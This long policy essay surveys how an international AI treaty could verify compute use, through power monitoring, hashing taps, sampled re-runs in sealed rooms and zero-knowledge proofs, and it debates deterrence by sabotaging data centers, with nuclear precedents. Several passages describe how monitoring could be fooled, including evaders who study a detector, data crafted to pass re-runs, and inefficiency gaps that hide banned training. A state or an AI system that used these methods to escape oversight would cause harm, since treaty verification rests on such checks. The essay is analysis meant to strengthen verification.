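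Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI treaty to rely mainly on continuous monitoring for verification. They would combine voluntary readings with data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. This would help find hidden sites, but it would also create much of the combined dataset that worries Daley.

### Safer devices and what they miss

Baker and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on one simple, public design for each device. They would also let Provers watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. Sampling can detect widespread tampering but would probably miss a single altered device. A country that dismantled 300 of 5,000 devices would probably find a hidden function if it were in 1% of them, but would have only a 6% chance of finding it if it were in just one.

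Open designs also help cheaters. Rahman and Tajdari's detector averaged 95.2% accuracy against unfamiliar disguises. The average fell to 92.2% when they included disguises by evaders who had studied the detector, and the detector caught the hardest of those only 43% of the time. The parties could publish the hardware and keep the detection software secret, but then the host would not know what the Verifier could infer.

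A one-way data link has a transmitter at the data center and only a receiver at the other end, so monitoring devices can send readings but can't receive commands through it. The Verifier therefore can't remotely adjust its detector when someone invents a new way to disguise a violation, or get more detail about a suspicious hour without sending someone to the site. Disconnecting the devices completely would be safer still, but the Verifier would then learn about a violation only when someone collected the readings.

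Cankaya and colleagues designed a network tap for the boundary of a data center. It hashes all data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the Prover a copy of the signal to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

The tap doesn't monitor activity inside the cluster, so it can't directly detect a hidden training run. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out, and it works only if guards or cameras make sure nobody carries them out on a drive. The number of hashes might still show how busy the site is, unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

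Delaying the readings by three months would make them much less useful for timing an attack, but the Verifier would also learn of a banned run three months late. Daley points out that a regime provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

It would be better to analyze the readings on site and send out only a daily message about whether there was an alarm. At the false-alarm rate in the simulation, 200 sites would produce one false alarm every five days, which inspectors could probably handle. A device with its own battery could send its message even during a power cut, so outsiders couldn't detect the outage from a missing message. The Verifier couldn't reanalyze old readings with better methods unless the Prover kept them. This arrangement suits a complete ban on training models at a site. If the site may train up to a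 limit, the Verifier also needs evidence about what the site computed.

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they reduced the number of readings 256-fold. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' weights and users' text. A probe that takes readings less often might make such theft harder, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

Another option is to restrict the chips and measure less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users but not the data that a large training run has to exchange. Inspectors would only need to check that the links stayed slow, which would reveal almost nothing about daily use. However, the site could no longer do large training runs, even those the treaty allowed.

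If the parties insist on an off switch, they could require several governments to approve each shutdown. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. If one key were enough, the chance that a thief could shut the chips down would be about 10% a year. If the switch needed three keys, the chance would be less than 0.01%. But an attacker who found a flaw in the switch itself might not need any keys.

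Slower shutdowns would also limit the damage. If each chip's permission lasted 30 days and the expiry dates were spread evenly, a rival that withheld renewals would stop only about a quarter of the chips in the first week. But monthly permissions would do little to prevent a banned run that takes under three hours. If the threshold were a thousand times higher, reaching it would take nearly four months on the same chips, and monthly permissions could interrupt the run. Leaving out the switch would not reduce detection, because a device can report a violation without being able to stop it.

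## Proving what a data center computed without revealing the work

A power meter can show that a data center was training a model, but not which model or whether the run stayed under an agreed limit. The Verifier needs workload attestation to establish those facts. Complete records would establish them but would also help an attacker choose a target, so researchers are trying to reduce what the Verifier sees to a single answer, such as pass or fail.

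Nuclear scientists have spent about three decades on the similar problem of letting inspectors confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

American and Soviet treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of checking a warhead without revealing design secrets. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need such a check, because a state could otherwise dismantle convincing fakes and keep the real ones.

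US national laboratories developed a method called template matching. Inspectors choose a deployed weapon at random and measure its warhead as the template, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. They then measure each warhead due for dismantling the same way and accept it if the measurements match.

The measurements would reveal a lot about the design, so the laboratories proposed hiding them behind an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. The inspector might see a green light for a match and a red one for a mismatch. But the host will worry that the device is storing the measurements, and the inspector will worry that it shows green for everything. Settling either worry requires proving that the device has no hidden functions, but its chips may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometers wide, too small for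 X-ray imaging to show.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a method that never records the secret. As an illustration, suppose a host has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. The host secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two bags. The inspector decides which bag to empty into which cup, then counts 100 marbles in each cup. The inspector now knows that the cups matched, but not whether they held 30 marbles or 60.

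Now suppose one cup holds only 25 marbles. The host could hide this by putting 75 in one of the bags, but the inspector has an even chance of pairing that bag with the other cup and counting 95 and 105. If they repeat the test five times with fresh bags, the host has about a 3% chance of avoiding detection.

With a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles. A neutron beam passes through the warhead into an array of detectors, which record hits as bubbles and need no electronics. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If that total is 5,000, random variation is about 71 bubbles either way. Removing enough uranium to let 300 extra neutrons reach one detector would raise its total to 5,300, an increase of more than four times the normal variation. Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations,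 where it exposed attempts to remove material from a test object. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues have since built an imaging system that protects an object's geometry in a similar way and tested it on matching and non-matching objects, as described in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025).

Kowitt and colleagues concentrated on making the device that measures the warhead simple enough to check. Neutrons of different energies travel at different speeds, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the arrival times show what the beam has passed through. A full record of arrival times would reveal too much, so their circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't. It displays the count on a row of small lights. The circuit has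 no software and about 500 common parts, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam stops inspectors from using the counts to work out what the warhead contains.

In the test, a plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the warhead and a plate of depleted uranium for a fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched plate and 0.482 for the depleted one, a difference of six standard deviations. But the plates were much simpler than a warhead, and the neutron source was so unsteady that the result uses only data from the two days when it was stable. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried plutonium, or a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape.

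Even this device requires some trust, because someone could swap a part during manufacture or shipping. As with the tools for counting chips, one safeguard is to make several copies. Kowitt and colleagues would have the inspectors supply them and the host take apart all but two, which the parties would use interchangeably. If two of ten copies were altered, the chance that both would remain in use is 2/(10 × 9), or about 2%. A single altered copy would remain in use 20% of the time, although its readings might then differ from the other copy's.

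No state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead, so none of these methods has been tested against a host with a real reason to cheat.

### Repeating part of the computation

In the most direct form of workload attestation, each AI chip would log and sign what it ran. Baker and colleagues think this would reveal the most about how chips are used, and some of the security features it needs are already common. But the parties would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and nobody could re-run a large AI model on a circuit of 500 parts.

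In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises the field to stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

A computation has one advantage over a warhead, which is that anyone with the same inputs and suitable chips can repeat it. The parties could check a training run as follows:

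1. The Prover divides the run into segments. For each segment, it hashes the model at the start, the data, the code and the model at the end, and gives the Verifier the hashes. These commit the Prover to its records. Each segment must begin with exactly the model that the previous one produced, which prevents the Prover from slipping in extra training between them.
2. The Verifier chooses some segments at random.
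3. The Prover takes the records of those segments into a sealed room with a small cluster of chips that both sides guard. The cluster confirms that the records match the hashes, then runs the segments again.
4. If the cluster produces the same model as the Prover did, the segment was real. Software in the room then checks whether it complied with the rules.
5. Only "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, and the cluster wipes its memory.

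In Cankaya's version of the room, each side brings its own computer and both process the same records. A verdict leaves only if the two computers agree. It first passes through the Prover's equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light signal, and the Verifier gets a copy to confirm that the Prover didn't change the verdict. The only parts both sides need to trust are simple ones that control where data can flow, such as one-way links and optical fiber splitters, which are essentially strands of glass fused together. As with the resistors in the warhead detector, an inspector can look at one under a microscope and see that it contains no logic.

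If the Prover cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different result or the two computers disagree, the parties have to investigate. The Verifier could deliberately make its own computer disagree to leak one bit of secret information each time, so Cankaya would limit how many such faults the parties tolerate.

Honest re-runs can also differ, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip performs trillions of such steps. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software can reproduce a language model's outputs exactly, even on a different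 type of Nvidia chip, if the Prover records enough about the original setup. The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced an output. The paper covers running finished models, and training across thousands of chips may be harder to reproduce.

Rare faults would still matter. If one honest re-run in 1,000 failed because of a hardware error, a Verifier that checked 775 segments a month would see at least one false failure in 54% of months. Treating every failed re-run as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but excusing failures would let a cheater blame real violations on faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of investigations that ends by attributing each failure to error or malice. Each investigation would probably reveal more about the site.

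### How much to check

The arithmetic is the same as for inspectors who open servers at random. If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 randomly chosen segments gives the Verifier a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of catching at least one false one. The chance is almost the same for any large total, whether 100,000 segments or ten million.

A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a month, which would make 720,000 segments of 100 chip-hours each. At the speed assumed earlier, a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 0.39% of the month's work.

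| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 re-runs catch one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.39% (one banned run) | 69% | 775 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

Re-running 775 segments would take 77,500 chip-hours, about 0.1% of the site's computing. A cluster of about 110 H100s could do it in a month if the work ran as fast as it did originally.

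A smaller sample would be enough to deter a state that planned to cheat every month. Even with only a 50% chance of catching the state in any one month, the Verifier would have a 98% chance of catching it within six months. But a state that needed only one secret run would have to escape detection only once.

All of this assumes that a false segment fails when the cluster re-runs it. But a Prover might design data or code that passes the re-run while hiding the training's real purpose. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

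### Accounting for the rest of the time

Random sampling can't catch a job that the Prover left out of the records, so the parties also have to use compute accounting to ensure that declared segments and idle time cover nearly all of the site's chip-hours.

The Prover could still exaggerate how many chip-hours its honest work took. If it declares 100 chip-hours for a segment and the trusted cluster finishes the same work in 95, the Prover may have run the job inefficiently or used the other five chip-hours for something else. Re-running more segments would not show which happened, because each would show the same gap. Over a month, a 5% gap at this site would come to 3.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 13 banned runs. Baker and colleagues also list this as an open problem, since the Verifier needs to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster.

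Power readings could lower the limit on how much computation a site can hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* describes a method in which the Verifier re-runs declared work on its own hardware, measures the energy used, and compares this with the site's meter. With every check and assumption in place, the upper limit on hidden computation falls about 20-fold. However, no Verifier can do this today. Energy use varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, and the Verifier has to assume some of the choices a cheater would make, such as the number format for the hidden work.

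The accounting is therefore the weakest part of the scheme. If the Verifier asked for more detailed power readings to compensate, the Prover would lose some of the secrecy the sealed room was meant to provide.

### Where to put the trusted cluster

Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center and building a "mutually verified data center" to run the confidential checks. Both sides would inspect the hardware and software of this shared center, which could be built on neutral ground.

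If the room were in a neutral country, neither rival could easily seize the machines or shut the other out. But the Prover would have to send records of its most valuable models abroad, where the host government or an intruder might obtain them. Cankaya would put the room inside the Prover's own facility so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The Verifier would then have to protect its equipment on a rival's territory, and a Prover that decided to break the agreement could lock the Verifier out.

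Getting confidential data safely into the room is a problem in either place. About 40 people discussed it at a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they mostly agreed on a basic design, and names this transfer as one of the key challenges.

A shared data center could itself be attacked, but destroying it would barely reduce either country's computing power. To check 40 sites with 100,000 H100s each at the rate described above, it would need about 4,300 H100s, which would cost about $130 million at $30,000 each and draw about six megawatts. Its address would be public from the start, and knowing it would not help anyone find the 40 sites.

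A state that wanted to escape the agreement, or a third party that wanted it to fail, might still sabotage the verification cluster. The damage would be limited if the data centers went on producing hashes and the Provers kept the matching records, because a replacement cluster could then work through the backlog. The Verifier might learn of a violation months late, but two smaller clusters in different countries would make such a delay less likely.

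The shared site is a more attractive target for spying than for bombing, because records from both countries' best models would pass through it. A single break-in there could expose far more than one at any of Cankaya's separate rooms. The shared cluster would also need its own monitoring, since 4,300 H100s could complete a banned training run in under three days.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI

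A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. The Prover would use its own machines to produce a mathematical proof that the work was as declared, and the Verifier would check the proof without handling the records. Cankaya treats this as a fallback until the technology matures. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the extra work that existing proof systems demand of the Prover "prohibitive" and proposes a lighter kind of proof. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic.

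*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) presents a design for proofs about training. An auditor can confirm that a hidden model satisfies a stated claim, such as a score on a set of test texts, without learning anything more about its weights. But the model's architecture, its training objective and the test texts are public. The proof also doesn't cover other work on the chips, so the parties would still need compute accounting.

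*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) describes a design for companies that sell access to their models, and states unusually clearly what the design reveals. This includes the length of each request's hidden reasoning, the timing of responses, model updates and a public log of outages. The design deliberately omits any running count of requests and any record of which machine handled each one.

This is a fairly good compromise for limiting what an attacker can learn. Without a running count, an attacker can't easily tell how busy the service is. The outage log could help an attacker confirm that a strike worked, although many cloud companies already publish their outages. Commercial services already give their customers most of the other items on the list, so the added exposure is small. A government using the same system for a military model might be less willing to publish when it updated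 the model.

Some checks depend on an outside answer, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every check of this kind, even if both sides have far more time than the original computation took.

One example is a company that wants to prove that a secret drug molecule works. If its business partner runs the laboratory test itself, the partner has to submit the molecule and so learns its structure. The paper's proof turns this into a puzzle in which the only way to check an answer is to ask about that answer. In that puzzle, any method that reliably rejects false claims gives the Verifier a fair chance of learning the secret.

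Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the limit. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove to its partner that it holds signed results without revealing them. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

The limit would not affect a rule about the number of training operations, because a computer can check that number without outside help. It could affect a rule that experts must judge a model safe before its release. The experts would have to see how the model behaved and sign their conclusions, which would make them targets for bribery.

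### What a pass or fail can reveal

If a site passes 99% of its monthly checks, each result carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. Hourly power readings rounded to 100 levels could carry up to about 4,800 bits over a month. By that measure, reporting only a pass or fail instead of the readings removes nearly everything an attacker could use.

But the measure doesn't account for which question was asked. "Did this site do any military work last month?" also has a one-bit answer, which could be enough to choose a target. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish among about a million possibilities. This is a concern with Cankaya's design, in which the Verifier could run new software on old records. The design allows this because a cheater can't predict what future software will find, but an honest Prover can't predict it either. The natural safeguard is for the room's computers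 to run only programs that both sides have signed, and the Prover should refuse to sign any program that would reveal more than the treaty requires.

The parties could use the work on six verification tasks that Daley cites to test each permitted question for leakage, but filterability would also require them to test the questions in combination. Daley also points out that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but a government would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

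### Cost and readiness

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. The design could in principle use parts that companies already sell, and Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months. In June the design was still a draft, and Cankaya was asking others to look for flaws in it before any laboratory testing.

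At the Berkeley workshop, participants planned small demonstrations with off-the-shelf components. For the network taps, they could use programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom circuits, which are more secure. A demonstration with programmable cards would show that the steps work together, but not that the system could keep out a hostile intelligence service.

Governments could test the equipment together before they negotiate a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with exercises that each country runs separately.

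### What these methods cannot hide

A sealed room can hide what a model was for, and a zero-knowledge proof can hide its weights, but neither can hide the data center's location or approximate size. The Verifier has to know the location to install taps and make sure that no cable bypasses them. Compute accounting needs a figure for the site's total compute, which reveals roughly how many chips it has. A proof could in principle keep the exact number secret, but the building, its power supply and the amount of monitoring equipment would still indicate the rough size.

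These methods also require more outside access to the building than a chip count. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the verification cables, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Sensors would check for hidden radio or acoustic signals, and inspectors would sometimes take components to a laboratory. The guards and technicians, like the inspectors, would learn the site's layout and routines. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The Prover could also limit them to the cable entrances and the sealed room, as long as the Verifier could confirm in some other way that there were no additional cables.

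## Vulnerability as a deterrent, and pledges not to attack

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements treat a data center's exposure to attack as a drawback to minimize. Some strategists think this exposure could help keep the peace, because a government that knows its rivals can destroy its data centers has less reason to race for dominance. Others want governments to promise not to attack one another's data centers.

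### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The three argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, perhaps by covertly degrading training runs at first and later by attacking the data centers. A government that expected this, they argue, would not try for dominance.

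The strategy would deliberately increase data centers' exposure to attack. It recommends building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and giving rivals enough transparency to tell a dangerous project from a site that serves consumers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also advises states not to harden their sites in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

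The best argument for MAIM is that the vulnerability already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier sites cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily. Military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. If states are going to consider sabotage anyway, they would be safer agreeing on warnings and limits first. MAIM also demands less of a state than nuclear deterrence does, because the state only has to stop a project. It doesn't have to survive a first strike or work out who attacked it.

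Governments have agreed to stay vulnerable before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defenses, partly so that neither could hope to win a nuclear war. But while the treaty left cities exposed, each side kept enough protected missiles to strike back. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic, because it depends on each side being able to disarm the other, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither being able to do so.

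### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argue that a state loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep racing. Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, stopping at 0, and being sabotaged at −5. Even with a 90% chance of sabotage, racing has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is better than stopping. At those odds, sabotage would deter the state only if the state valued being sabotaged at less than about −11. Losing the chips alone might not be that bad for the state, but the risk of a wider war could be.

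Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter. A state that raced anyway would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its sites while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended.

Another problem is that the attacked state could threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer American superiority to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

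A dispute in 2026 suggested how a strike might escalate. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended a planning exercise on when and how the United States might act to keep China from reaching human-level AI. The report's summary does not mention strikes, but Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that its author had raised the idea of attacking Chinese data centers. Hu Xijin (2026), a retired Chinese newspaper editor with a large online following, replied on the news site ifeng that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets on American soil. Hu holds no office, and Chinese officials may be more cautious. But if they think at all similarly, low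 casualties would not be enough to keep a strike on a remote data center from escalating.

Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He may be right about attacking a whole AI industry, but MAIM would only require stopping the leading project, which might depend on a few very large sites. If developers learn to train across many smaller sites, Mazarr's objection becomes much stronger.

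Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI:

| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

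Multiplying these estimates gives a probability of about 25%, but they are one person's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%.

### Attacking on a false alarm

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. American officials could mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack. They could also miss a real attempt that depended on better algorithms rather than more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than its American competitors.

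Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a secret bid in a given year. Suppose also that the other side's intelligence services would notice a real bid 90% of the time, but would mistake ordinary work for one 10% of the time. An alarm would then be correct only 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, of the time, and a government that attacked on every alarm would usually attack an innocent rival. If workload attestation cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, an alarm would be correct 83% of the time. So a record that helps an attacker choose a target can also give it a reason not to attack, and a state that reveals nothing about its data centers is not necessarily safer.

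The right record may not exist. The activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human help. Much of that work would involve running finished models, so a power meter might not distinguish it from a busy chatbot service. The Verifier would need to know what the models were working on, which developers would be especially reluctant to reveal. A limit on training operations would be easier to check, but a developer might make dangerous progress without exceeding it.

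Hendrycks and Khoja think the limits can start out vague. Governments could clarify them in talks, and a small act of sabotage could warn a rival that it had gone too far. They also cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to investigate an alarm. AI Frontiers warns that a breakthrough could take only days. If so, a government might have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and losing the chance to attack.

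### A treaty right to destroy chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make the threat of attack subject to rules. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere, not just to preserve a balance between great powers. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary points out that gathering chips into declared sites would help with enforcement by making the chips easier to destroy.

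Article XII of the version published with the book sets the conditions for an attack. A party needs credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. It should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. It may then sabotage the project, seize chips or destroy them by military force, but it must limit harm to civilians and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and an executive council reviews it afterward.

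If superintelligence could kill everyone, an unenforceable treaty is not much use. Data centers are fairly good targets for enforcement because a strike on one could stop a violation with far fewer deaths than an invasion. Publishing the conditions for a strike in advance would also let states know how to avoid one, and make it harder for an aggressor to use AI as an excuse for a wider war.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets the attacker judge the evidence first, which is its weak point. It says the parties will assume that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A very large site could exceed the training limit within hours, perhaps by mistake. The party responsible would have to report and halt the run, and an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. But if another party attacked anyway, the treaty's council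 could object only after the chips were destroyed. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the treaty's council, but no vetoes.

A state that feared misuse of this power might refuse to declare its sites. The draft's defenders could answer that hiding a cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s would itself violate the treaty, so a hidden site, if found, would be in more danger than a declared one. This argument works for large sites, which rivals can usually find anyway, but less well for small ones, particularly in countries that do not expect the great powers to treat them fairly. Other governments will remember that Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that had been under inspection.

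In Coe and Vaynman's model, a right to attack makes cheating less attractive to B by increasing the punishment, but it also makes breaking the deal more attractive to A, which can attack B with legal cover and perhaps without reprisals from other states. Which effect is larger depends on whether B believes A would attack only after a real violation.

### The pact between India and Pakistan

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about nuclear sites, and it has lasted more than three decades.

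After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two governments reached a verbal understanding in 1985 and signed an agreement in Islamabad on December 31, 1988. Each promised not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect on January 27, 1991.

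The agreement covers power and research reactors; plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel; and sites that store significant quantities of radioactive material, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Every January 1, each country tells the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. It must also report any change, but it does not have to describe what happens at the sites. Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi. Husain (2026) reported in *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* that the first exchange took place in 1992 and the 35th in January 2026.

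The agreement has no inspections, so neither side can check whether the other's list is complete. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) says only that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities. Leaving a site off the list keeps it secret but may make it harder to claim protection for it, so each government can decide whether it values secrecy or protection more.

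*Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a University of Maryland paper written before the 2025 fighting, found that both countries had complied in peace and in conflict. The agreement faced a harder test in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other for four days with missiles, drones and artillery after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Rumors spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. No public evidence shows that either side attacked a listed site, but the lists are secret, so outsiders cannot check every target against them. The countries exchanged lists again less than eight months after the fighting.

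The agreement may not be the reason for the restraint, since both countries have nuclear weapons and an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the border or start a nuclear war. Still, the two rivals have given each other exact coordinates for decades, including during a war, and neither is known to have used them for an attack. Extending the pledge to other kinds of targets has been harder. According to NTI, Pakistan has always refused India's repeated proposals to add civilian and economic targets.

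### What the law protects

Article 56 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacking a nuclear power station if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only if the station gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. Russia has ratified it but still seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in 2022.

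Article 56 does not mention enrichment plants or research reactors, but resolutions by international bodies go further. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak as a violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The IAEA's General Conference declared in 1985 and 1990 that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the Charter's principles.

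| Site | Article 56 | IAEA resolutions | India-Pakistan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power station | Protected, with exceptions | Protected if peaceful | Protected |
| Enrichment plant | Not covered | Protected if peaceful | Protected |
| Data center | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The resolutions have not prevented attacks. Israel faced no UN sanctions over Osirak, and the United States, which can veto any action by the Security Council, was one of the countries that bombed Iran's sites in 2025.

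Data centers have only the general protection that the law of war gives civilian property. An attacker may not target a site unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. Under American military doctrine, the first test also covers objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, which could include more commercial sites.

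Suppose a cloud data center has 50 customers, and one is an army unit that uses it to process drone footage. That use could make the building a lawful target, but the attacker would have to weigh the effects on the other 49, which might include a hospital. If the army could switch to a backup within minutes, destroying the building would bring little military advantage, so it would be harder to justify. Backups can therefore strengthen a site's legal protection as well as limit the damage from an attack.

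The law on the loss of records is less settled. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an "object" in the legal sense. On that view, the rules protecting civilian property might not cover a cyberattack that wiped a company's files without damaging its equipment.

An attack to stop a rival's AI program might well come in peacetime, when the first question would be whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and Article XII also cites the right of self-defense. But extending self-defense from imminent attacks to a training run that might make a rival dominant in a few years would be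 a big step, and few governments have accepted anything like it.

### What a non-attack clause could achieve

An AI agreement could fill part of this gap by forbidding attacks on declared data centers. Between the United States and China, the main benefit might come before any war. States would have a reason to declare their sites, because the ban would protect them. A clause as broad as India and Pakistan's would also cover sabotage, and the parties could add cyberattacks explicitly. Violations would be easier to recognize than violations of a general promise to behave peacefully.

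A pledge not to attack data centers would be weaker than the one about nuclear plants because bombing a data center does not release radiation. In a major war, each side would be strongly tempted to destroy computing that helped the other fight. The parties could exclude military computing from the protection, but then the list would show which sites were military. Protecting every declared site would avoid that problem but would let a state hide its war planning in a protected building. The least bad arrangement might be to keep military computing at separate sites, outside both the protection and the most detailed declarations, provided the Verifier had another way to check that those sites stayed small.

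The parties would also have to decide what happens after a violation. If a finding by the inspectors ended a site's protection, it could look like permission to bomb, and governments would put great pressure on the inspectors. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. It would be safer to respond to a violation first by ordering the chips switched off while inspectors watched, with the protection still in force.

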